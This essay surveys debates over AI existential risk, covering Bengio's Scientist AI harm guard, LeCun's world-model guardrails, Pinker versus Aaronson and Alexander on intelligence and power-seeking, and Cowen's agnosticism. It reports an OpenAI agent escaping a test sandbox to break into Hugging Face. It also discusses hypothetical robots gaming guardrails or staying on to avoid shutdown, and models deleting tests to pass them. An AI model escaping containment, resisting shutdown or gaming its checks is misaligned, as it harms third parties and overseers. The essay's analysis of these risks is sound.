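In 2025, LeCun said Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts was a simplified version of his own long-held view that engineers should hardwire AI with objectives and guardrails, including submission to people and empathy. The two agree more on this than their public quarrel suggests. Both want AI to have drives it can't remove, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build them.

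In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own in the world. One part would propose theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Companies could use the system to guard their existing AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

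The guard is supposed to keep many theories in mind instead of relying on the best one:

P(harm) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true)

Suppose a guard must block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. One theory, with a 90% chance of being right, puts an action's chance of harm at 0.1%, and a rival theory, with a 10% chance of being right, puts it at 30%. A guard that used only the likelier theory would allow the action. Averaging over both gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so the guard would block it. Bengio wants the machine to be cautious because it is unsure, much as Russell does with the off switch, but he puts the uncertainty into a separate system that has nothing to gain from the outcome.

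One obvious difficulty with the plan is that someone still has to decide what counts as harm. A very good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it which action would best achieve some aim and then carry out the answer. And companies are competing to sell systems that act, so a careful adviser that sometimes vetoes those systems may be hard to sell unless the law requires one. Bengio is nonetheless more optimistic "by a big margin" because of this research, Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports him saying that companies racing for dominance could cause human extinction within ten years by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own. He seems more optimistic that a solution exists than that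 companies will adopt it.

### LeCun on LLMs as a dead end

The best-known part of LeCun's case is his view of LLMs. An LLM writes one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. In 2023 LeCun argued that errors must therefore accumulate. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of a thousand words has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of ten thousand words has almost none.

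LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't correct its earlier mistakes. Models that reason at length often do, and the growth in METR's time horizons is hard to reconcile with errors that compound as he described.

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information to teach a model how the physical world behaves. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around fifty times as much as the text used to train a large LLM. This is a fair point about robots, which still struggle with jobs that a child finds easy, but a weaker one about intelligence in general, since people who are blind from birth take in far less data and reason just as well.

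LeCun has made enough dated predictions for others to check some of them.

| Date | LeCun's prediction or claim | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Machines will do most of their learning by predicting unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning will be only the cherry on the cake. | LLMs do most of their learning this way. Reinforcement learning has become much more important than a cherry. |
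| January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. |
| June 2023 | LLMs that write word by word will disappear within five years. | The deadline is June 2028. They still underlie the leading chatbots and agents. |
| June 2023 | AI systems won't take over the world "anytime soon". | Correct so far. |
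| February 2024 | Nobody knows how to make generative models predict video properly. | OpenAI showed Sora, which makes realistic video from text, within days. LeCun replied that realistic video doesn't prove an understanding of physics. |
| January 2025 | The current kind of LLM has three to five years left. | The deadline falls between 2028 and 2030. |

LeCun was right about how machines would learn, years before most people, but wrong about particular things he said LLMs would never do. His forecast that something else will replace LLMs is still open, though he has moved the date back by up to two years. Worriers have also made wrong predictions. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need more radiologists.

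LeCun has also made a concession. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those exceptions are large, because mathematics used to be a standard example of original thought and AI companies need software to build better AI.

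The point matters because LeCun doesn't think LLMs are safe. He told The Hub in 2023 that they are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected to reach human-level intelligence by scaling them up should expect the result to be unsafe too. He wasn't worried, because he didn't think scaling would produce human-level intelligence. If he is wrong about that, his own argument is a reason for concern. In Seoul he was milder, saying that companies can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. That is partly true, but an agent whose answers all sound polite can still do damage through its actions.

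### A machine with built-in objectives

What LeCun wants instead is a design he set out in 2022, in a paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and now calls objective-driven AI. It centres on a world model, a part of the system that learns, largely from video, to predict what will happen next. The system considers a possible series of actions, uses the world model to predict the states that would follow, and adds up a cost for each state. It then picks the series with the lowest total:

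total cost = the sum, over all predicted states, of (task cost + guardrail cost)

The task cost measures how far the system is from finishing the job, and the guardrail cost penalises whatever the designers want it to avoid. For example, a robot fetching coffee might have a task cost of one point per second and a guardrail cost of 1,000 points for bumping into somebody. A route through a crowded corridor takes 20 seconds with a 5% chance of a collision, so its expected cost is 20 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 70 points. An empty detour takes 45 seconds, so its expected cost is 45 points and the robot chooses it.

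LeCun's design would improve on fine-tuning in one respect. Fine-tuning an LLM makes bad behaviour less likely, but users keep finding prompts that bring it back. In LeCun's design, the system can't choose an action without taking the guardrail into account. He also expects such machines to be subservient, because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

Bengio replies that it's very hard to tell a machine exactly what people want. He cites evidence from economics and from more than a decade of work on reinforcement learning, and expects a gap between the written objective and the intended one that a capable system could widen. Suppose the coffee robot could lock the office doors first, which takes ten seconds. The corridor would then be empty, and the penalty for the trip would be only 30 points. The robot would trap everybody in their rooms without breaking any rule its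 designers wrote. They could add a rule about doors, but a better planner would search through more plans and find more omissions. The guardrail also depends on accurate predictions. If the world model wrongly estimates the chance of a collision at 1%, the penalty for using the crowded corridor is 30 points and the robot pushes through the crowd.

Nobody can write a formula for "harm" the way they can for seconds, either. The system would have to learn to recognise harm from examples, and it would then search for plans that its own imperfect detector scores as harmless. LeCun compares guardrails to laws, which societies have long used to steer powerful organisations whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The comparison is a good one, but legislators close loopholes after people have exploited them, and they rely on courts and police who are stronger than nearly all offenders.

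LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that nobody had built his controllable design, "so we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he was in early talks to fund a company for world models, and that he had said such systems might take about a decade to mature. On that schedule, his design would arrive around 2035. Meanwhile, companies will keep building more capable agents out of LLMs.

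### Jet engines and the first failure

LeCun's broadest argument is that AI safety is ordinary engineering. He told The Hub that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930", several years before anyone had run one. Engineers made turbojets reliable enough to carry people across oceans by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. He expects AI to develop the same way, rather than through the sudden arrival of a superintelligence. Researchers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox where anyone can turn them off, and gradually make them smarter. In Seoul he went further and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

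The history of jets supports LeCun on how engineers learn. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Airlines grounded the fleet. Salvage crews raised wreckage from the seabed, and engineers at Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked. The cause was metal fatigue in the cabin. Engineers could find it only because investigators were still alive to do the work and the remaining aircraft stayed on the ground. Hinton's main objection, the one-try argument in brief, is that people get no second chance if AI takes over.

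LeCun can answer, as Christiano does, that gradual progress will produce plenty of survivable failures first. This is probably right and is the strongest part of his case, though companies may not stop to learn from those failures. His support for open-source AI complicates this, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way an airline can ground a fleet. He thinks openness helps on balance, since well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones, have more money and will have more powerful AI. That assumes well-meaning people can control their AI and that defence is about as easy as attack. Defence may be harder against an engineered virus, for example.

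He also points to technologies that people gave up because they were dangerous, such as nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a rocket propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Orion is an awkward example for someone who opposes slowing AI down, because governments did at least as much as engineers to stop it. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space was a major reason the project ended.

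### The Munk Debate

The two sides met on stage in Toronto on 22 June 2023 to debate the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies complex systems, argued against.

Before the debate, Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones. A malicious person might use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither needed nor in control. LeCun's turbojet comparison doesn't help much with the third danger, because every machine involved could be working as designed. Mitchell thought only malicious use was plausible, and doubted that even this could end humanity,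 because a complex society has many layers that protect it from a sudden shock.

LeCun and Mitchell were uneasy partners, because LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and that engineers would make it safe, while Mitchell thought it was still a long way off. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that this disagreement helped LeCun and Mitchell by making LeCun look like the moderate between two extremes.

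The organiser scores its debates by how far the audience moves. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3% and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A reader of von Wendt's article copied the tallies from the organiser's page:

| | For the resolution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

An earlier figure of 61% to 39%, which von Wendt took from the end of the video, still circulates. The voting system had broken down that evening, so the organiser collected the final votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. If 250 did, chance would typically move the result by about three points. People who answered the email may also differ from those who didn't.

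So LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, although the audience still disagreed with them by nearly two to one. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that is the net change. People who switched in opposite directions cancel out, so many more may have changed their minds. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to.

### One break-in, two readings

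In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test on agents built from some of its most advanced models, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, based on OpenAI's own account, that the AI escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets.

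LeCun told Forlini that incidents like this are "totally preventable" and that many AI companies don't understand the basics of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible. Hinton sees the same event as science fiction coming true. He told the Guardian that a few years ago, the idea of a group of AIs getting out of control and learning to communicate with one another would have counted as pure fantasy.

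They hardly disagree about the facts. Even if OpenAI built the sandbox badly, its agents found the holes and used them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. Hinton sees this as an example of how harmful subgoals arise. LeCun can fairly say that it supports his warning that LLMs can't be fully controlled, but it weakens the rest of his case. The sandbox was the safeguard he had described in 2023 as the way to develop AI step by step, and one of the best-funded companies in the field got it wrong. He had also said that people wouldn't want dangerous machines and that nobody had an incentive to build them.

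On the other hand, the damage was limited, and engineers could study what had happened and fix it, as they did with the Comet. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that AI companies are weak on cybersecurity, but called this one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". If LeCun is right, better containment should make such escapes rarer even as the models improve, but if Hinton is right, improved models will keep finding holes that their makers missed, and the consequences will get worse.

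## Steven Pinker against Scott Aaronson and Scott Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and human nature, has argued since 2018 that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. LeCun argues much the same, but Pinker, unlike him, doesn't build AI and bases his case mostly on what psychology and evolution suggest about minds. His two main opponents are Scott Alexander and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing.

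Pinker set out his case in a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a long defence of reason, science and progress. In the same chapter he also plays down several other threats to humanity. He had consulted Aaronson about entropy while writing the book. Aaronson praised it in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* and said the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his own name.

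Pinker and Aaronson argued about AI in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Aaronson published two essays by Pinker, with his own reply between them, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, and hosted a second round in July.

The quarrel with Alexander is less friendly. On 20 September 2026, after some social media posts by Pinker, Alexander accused him of calling worriers paranoid and preposterous and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and that he hadn't found the only one he took part in edifying, though his side won. He denied insulting anyone and offered a list of arguments instead. On 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, answered the arguments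 and called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker (2026) replied at great length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Four days later he made his case again on Shermer's podcast, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

### Is intelligence a quantity?

Pinker thinks worriers treat intelligence as a kind of wonder stuff. In this view, animals have a little of it, people have more, Einstein had more still, and a superintelligence will have so much that it can do anything. He told Aaronson that intelligence is better defined as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is clever, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments,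 and that "general intelligence" is meaningless when applied to machines. He repeated the point to the physicist David Deutsch in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, calling intelligence a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments.

Two readers of the 2022 exchange described general intelligence without assuming a wonder stuff or a machine that can solve every problem. Andrew Gauthier replied that Pinker was confusing a strategy with whatever produces it. The same player can work out how to play under either set of rules, and can also drive a car and look after children. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, suggested a testable definition, in which a system counts as generally intelligent if it could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions. He would start with jobs that people can do remotely, to leave robots out of it.

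Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. His example was an AI that thinks exactly as Einstein did, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, all talking to one another. Aaronson thinks anybody would call this superintelligent. If so, the idea makes sense, and the remaining question is whether engineers can build something like it.

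Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum physics, and his remedy for nuclear weapons was a world government, so a faster Einstein would also give impractical political advice faster. Pinker added that speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson called this a switcheroo, because his machine was already as good as Einstein at ignoring hopeless theories before he sped it up.

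Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and frequent co-author of Gary Marcus, had a better objection. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin. The likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis granted that a fast Einstein might have produced general relativity within a week, but he doubted that anyone could say how much more would have followed. That is a reasonable doubt about what a thousand years of thought would yield, but Aaronson's example depends mostly on the first week's result, which Davis granted was possible.

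### Evidence from animals and GPT models

Alexander thinks the argument can be made without philosophy. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that this will happen just below human level.

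Alexander's evidence that "more intelligent" means something for very different minds comes from Pinker's own field. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander says researchers have found something similar in rats. He also cites Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, who compared primates by how often scientists had reported behaviours such as using tools, inventing new behaviour and learning from one another. Species that did a lot of one tended to do a lot of the others. For birds, he cites a study by Evan MacLean and colleagues. He adds that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being trained specifically for these tasks.

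This is good evidence against the idea that every mental skill is a separate gadget, but weaker evidence for a single quantity that can keep growing. Pinker accepts that *g* exists in people, but compares it to horsepower, a real measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is a little awkward for him, since engineers have increased horsepower enormously. Some of the animal evidence is also narrower than Alexander suggests. MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species two tests of self-control, which is only one part of intelligence. And rankings of species hide some large exceptions, such as Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers thousands of places where it has buried seeds.

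The GPT models raise a different problem, because each generation had more chips, data and engineers than the last. The models' skills would probably have improved together even if those skills had nothing in common. Mobile phones' cameras, batteries and screens have also improved together, and nobody attributes that to a general factor of phone quality. Alexander's point about untrained skills partly answers this, because a better camera doesn't make a battery last longer, whereas learning to predict text made models better at arithmetic and translation.

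Even if general ability is real and still rising, it may not bring a proportional increase in power. An article by the commentator Richard Hanania on diminishing returns to intelligence led to an email discussion with Pinker, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Someone who believes in diminishing returns can agree with everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and still doubt that a machine twice as clever could do twice as much in the world. This is probably a stronger argument for sceptics than denying that general intelligence exists.

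### What Pinker doubted, and what happened

Alexander also accuses Pinker of doubting, with each new GPT, that the next would be much cleverer. One of their disagreements in 2022 was over a question GPT-3 sometimes got wrong: if you put two trophies on a table and add another, how many are there? Alexander expected larger models to get it right, and Pinker was doubtful.

| Date | Pinker's doubt | What has happened since |
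|---|---|---|
| 2019, around the time of GPT-2 | By Alexander's account, he thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. | GPT-3 arrived in 2020 and could do much more. |
| June 2022 | Would each new GPT avoid the last one's blunders? "Perhaps, though I doubt it." | GPT-4 could count the trophies. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. |
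| June 2022 | Nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show it off. | People now use LLMs for all three. |
| February 2023 | AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially." | METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, or eightfold a year. That is exponential growth, at least on METR's tasks. |

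Pinker's expectations about AI progress have been too low every time. But he did say "perhaps", and he admitted in 2022 that large neural networks had already refuted his intuitions. He also wrote that the disappearance of the blunders wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence, so their disappearance doesn't refute his definition.

However, Pinker expected the blunders to persist because he thought, following Marcus and Davis, that models trained on text lacked a model of the world and that huge training sets could at best partly compensate for this. Either the models have since acquired something like a world model or they need one less than he thought. But the 2022 argument was about making models bigger, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length. The results therefore count more against Pinker's doubts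 about AI than against his doubts about size alone.

Aaronson has moved in the other direction, towards worry. In 2022 he compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid in early 2020. In February, he wrote, sensible people looked for the mistake in the alarming extrapolation, and in March they realised it was right. He put his own view of AI at about 26 February. In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, and that the least he could do was update his views.

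### Knowledge and slow experiments

Pinker also argues that a superintelligence would still have to wait for results from the physical world. He told Aaronson that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time however clever their designers are.

He is right, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of a research project that consists of waiting for experiments, and suppose that AI does everything else a thousand times faster. Then:

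speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/1,000)

If experiments take up half the time, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If they take up a tenth, it goes about ten times as fast, and if they take up a hundredth, about ninety times.

So the limit depends on the field. It is tight in medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years. It hardly exists in mathematics, where f is close to zero and AI has made major progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Mowshowitz sums up Aaronson's reaction to the recent run of AI proofs as a two-word expletive repeated four times.

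Theoretical physics is somewhere in the middle. Another reader of the 2022 exchange, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories Einstein needed for special relativity existed by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years earlier without any new experiments. Existing data may well contain other discoveries that nobody has noticed. AI could also choose experiments better and run more of them at once.

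The need for experiments makes a sudden takeover less likely, especially one that relies on something like advanced nanotechnology, which would take a lot of trial and error. The delay gives people more time to notice trouble. This argument is less reassuring about attacks that need little new science, such as hacking.

### The wish to dominate

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker says that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that people want power because natural selection is competitive and gave their ancestors a desire for it along with intelligence. Engineers design AI, so he sees no reason to expect an intelligent system to want power too. He adds that women are an example of advanced intelligence without an urge to conquer. In 2022 he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination".

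Aaronson answered that an AI could be dangerous without any such lust if it had a different idea of how the world should be and the power to bring it about. He pointed out that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, usually because the animals were in the way or people didn't care enough to protect them, and seldom because people wanted to dominate them.

Instrumental convergence explains why such conflicts could arise from almost any goal. For example, suppose a robot could end up in one of four situations. If it lets people switch it off, it ends up in the first. If it stays on, it can choose any of the other three. If its favourite situation is picked at random, there is a three in four chance that it can get what it wants only by staying on, even though nobody gave it a desire to stay on. With a hundred situations, 99 of them open only to a robot that is still running,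 the chance rises to 99%. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, which come from the structure of the choices, not from evolution. John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter on the 2022 exchange, gave the example of a selfless altruist who wants to end world poverty. This would be much easier for an unchallenged dictator, so the altruist has a reason to become one without caring about power.

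In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the exchange, one admirer of Pinker's books was saddened that he had argued about AI for years without seeming to know this idea. Another reader recalled that Stuart Russell had put it to Pinker in a podcast debate, so he had at least heard of it.

Pinker mostly replies that nobody has to build such a machine. In *Enlightenment Now* he grants that one can imagine a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and impossible to tamper with, and he advises against building one. He told Aaronson that intelligent systems have several goals and have to trade them off, and he called scenarios in which an AI gets a single goal such as "cure cancer" preposterous. This is a serious answer to the example of the robot with four choices. The robot's makers wouldn't choose its favourite situation at random.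 They could make it value obeying the off switch and give it modest tasks for which resisting people isn't worth the trouble. Turner himself has warned against reading the theorems as predictions about real, trained systems.

According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Pinker adds in his November essay that AI depends on people for its chips and electricity. He regards this dependence as a safeguard, since an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of power. That is a good reason for an AI not to attack today, but it becomes weaker once robots can run power stations and chip factories, and an AI could wait until then. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves.

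Worriers agree with Pinker that intelligence alone doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which follows from orthogonality. But his conclusion also depends on engineers being able to reliably give an AI the goals they want, and his argument about evolution doesn't show that they can. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although OpenAI hadn't asked them to and, as far as anyone knows, they had no wish to dominate anyone. But the break-in was far from an attempt to gain power over the world.

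The contrast between evolved and designed minds is also less sharp for LLMs than for ordinary software. LLMs learn from text by people who care about status and power, and could pick up some of the same motives. Companies also keep and develop the models that do best in the market, which is a little like natural selection.

### Would a paperclip maximiser be stupid?

Pinker told Alexander that he still finds most of the doom stories preposterous, and the first one he named was the machine that turns people into paperclips. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that this story depends on an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see that nobody wanted that. He considers balancing conflicting aims part of intelligence itself, so a machine that couldn't do it would suffer from artificial stupidity. He says the story also depends on engineers clever enough to build the machine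 but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it.

The usual reply to the first part is that the AI might know what people wanted and not care, just as people who use contraception know that sex evolved for reproduction and don't care. Pinker's own definition supports this reply, since he told Aaronson that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and that a strategy is clever or stupid only in relation to a goal. So turning people into paperclips is stupid only if you want something besides paperclips. Pinker therefore can't say that a machine would be too intelligent to have such a goal, though he can still say that a sensible engineer would never choose it.

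LLMs give Pinker's view some support. Many early stories about AI risk involved a machine that takes a short instruction literally, like the genie in a fairy tale. Today's models are good at working out what people mean, and if you ask one for a lot of paperclips, it will probably ask how many you need. This makes the literal genie less plausible than it was in 2018. The remaining worry is that training may reward the wrong behaviour even when a model understands what people want. For example, a model that deletes software tests in order to pass them may still be able to explain that the programmer wanted working code.

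Aaronson asked how anyone could be confident that no organisation will ever release an AI with an open-ended goal and wide freedom to act. If fifty organisations each have an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The chance of extinction from such a release would be lower, because the AI might be too weak to do much harm or other AIs might stop it. Araújo suggested that the goal might be to raise a company's share price, which is easier to imagine than a fixation on paperclips. Barak thought Pinker's side had the better picture of the near future. He expected people to work with machines on particular tasks and not to "give the machine the keys to everything".

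Aaronson then supposed that Pinker was right, and that every AI would have a narrow task, such as writing a popular book or proving a theorem. If AI did each of these better than the best people, people would be needed for very little, and might end up living in what he called "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". He would much prefer this to annihilation, but people would still have lost control. This could happen without any stupidity by engineers or machines, if people kept choosing AI for the jobs it did better.

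### Failed prophecies and the cost of alarm

Pinker puts the fear of AI in a long line of predicted disasters that never came, including the Y2K bug, which was supposed to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. The title of his November essay comes from Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about nuclear war. He uses the "AI 2027" scenario to make the same point, though its main year was then still about six weeks away.

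Failed prophecies of doom are a reason to discount the next one, but only up to a point. If fifty comparable prophecies had all failed, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for cases where nothing else is known, would give the next one a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2%. It would take roughly ten thousand failures to lower this to LeCun's 0.01%. The rule is crude, since people do know other things about AI and the prophecies differ, but it suggests that past failures alone can't make the risk negligible.

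The record of failed prophecies is also biased, because nobody would survive to look back on a prophecy of human extinction that came true. Every generation will find that all such prophecies failed, whether the danger was tiny or large. Some prophecies also fail because people act on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before the deadline, which is one reason so little happened. Aaronson agrees that resisting an alarming extrapolation is often right, and gives Y2K and the many disease outbreaks that die out as examples. His point about Covid was that the same habit can be wrong a month later.

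Pinker also thinks that alarm does damage. *Enlightenment Now* argues that false alarms can cause disasters. Fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out not to exist, fed the nuclear arms race, and fear of Iraqi weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion. The book also argues that people have limited attention, and that those who expect the world to end may stop trying to improve it. In 2022 Pinker worried that clever people were putting their effort into AI safety because of a vague idea of intelligence.

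Anyone who supports Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty should answer the comparison with Iraq, because the treaty would allow military strikes on data centres, and a mistaken belief about one could start a war. Alarm about AI has also advertised how powerful it might become. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and might have done more than anyone to speed it up. These are real drawbacks, but whether they outweigh the benefits depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is, so this argument can't do much to persuade someone who is undecided about the others.

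### Where they agree

Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it, though by his account Alexander would accept a permanent ban on machines smarter than people if alignment research failed to keep up.

The two sides also agree on more of the theory than their tone suggests. Both think intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, and they accept that *g* is real in people. Pinker has never claimed that AI is harmless. In 2022 he named three risks: mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by algorithms, and systems built to deceive. He also said he was "all for safety".

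They would regulate different things, though. Pinker told Aaronson that each hazard would probably need its own mixture of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. According to Robbins, Pinker's safeguards in November included making companies liable for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power. Regulators can deal with each product as its faults appear if AIs are a collection of gadgets, but they may have to act before anyone trains a model if the danger comes from general ability. Liability gives companies good reason to prevent accidents they could pay for, but it couldn't be enforced after an extinction.

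## Tyler Cowen: uncertainty, markets and the demand for a formal model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, shares few of Pinker's doubts about what AI can do. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) said he wasn't "a Gary Marcus sort of denialist" and fully accepted that AI would become very powerful. He expects people to have to rebuild almost every institution. But in an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world.

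Cowen, an economist with an interest in history, focuses on how much anyone can know in advance, what would be lost by stopping AI development, and why worriers don't invest as though they believed what they say. He doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's premises one by one.

### Fire and the printing press

Cowen (2023) made his main argument in a March essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He says most living Americans have spent their lives protected by their country's dominance and by the absence of truly radical new technology, and that AI is about to end at least the second of these protections. He argues that nobody can predict what will follow, just as the first printers had no idea that their invention would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose the printing press "in a heartbeat".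 He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, meaning that every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many.

Cowen also has an explanation for why clever people talk themselves into fear. He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, so a disaster is easier to describe than a good future, which needs many things to fit together in ways nobody can spell out beforehand. The longer people reason about the future from scratch, he thinks, the gloomier they get. This probably happens, and it is a reason to give less weight to a high P(doom) that someone reached by imagining scenarios. The explanation fits Hinton less well, since he changed his mind over a technical point about how digital networks share what they learn.

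The argument's main weakness is the step from specific scenarios to extinction in general. Suppose 200 chains of events could lead from advanced AI to extinction, each has a 0.1% chance, and no two can both happen. Each is a distant possibility, but the total risk is 20%. Unpredictable long-run effects also don't rule out predictable short-run ones. In 1950 nobody could have foreseen what nuclear power would do to society, but an engineer could have looked at a reactor design and seen that it would melt down. Worriers think they are in the engineer's position, while Cowen thinks they are closer to someone in 1450 forecasting the effects of print.

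### The "safe uncertainty" charge

Scott Alexander, who then put the chance of extinction at 33%, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of the argument, so he tested three possible versions on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

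The first version relies on base rates. Major inventions have never killed everyone, so without strong evidence people should assume that the next one won't. Alexander replies that there is no base rate for alien starships, and that calling AI an "invention" already assumes the answer. Someone could equally call it a more intelligent successor species. He counts about a dozen of those in human evolution and says each wiped out the one before. His count is doubtful, because some of the older species evolved into the newer ones rather than being killed by them, but he only needs to show that the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of comparison.

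In the second version, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus. But anyone can lengthen the list by splitting harmless outcomes into smaller ones, without making the aliens any safer. In the third version, anything unproven has no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when experts told the public there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had studied the question.

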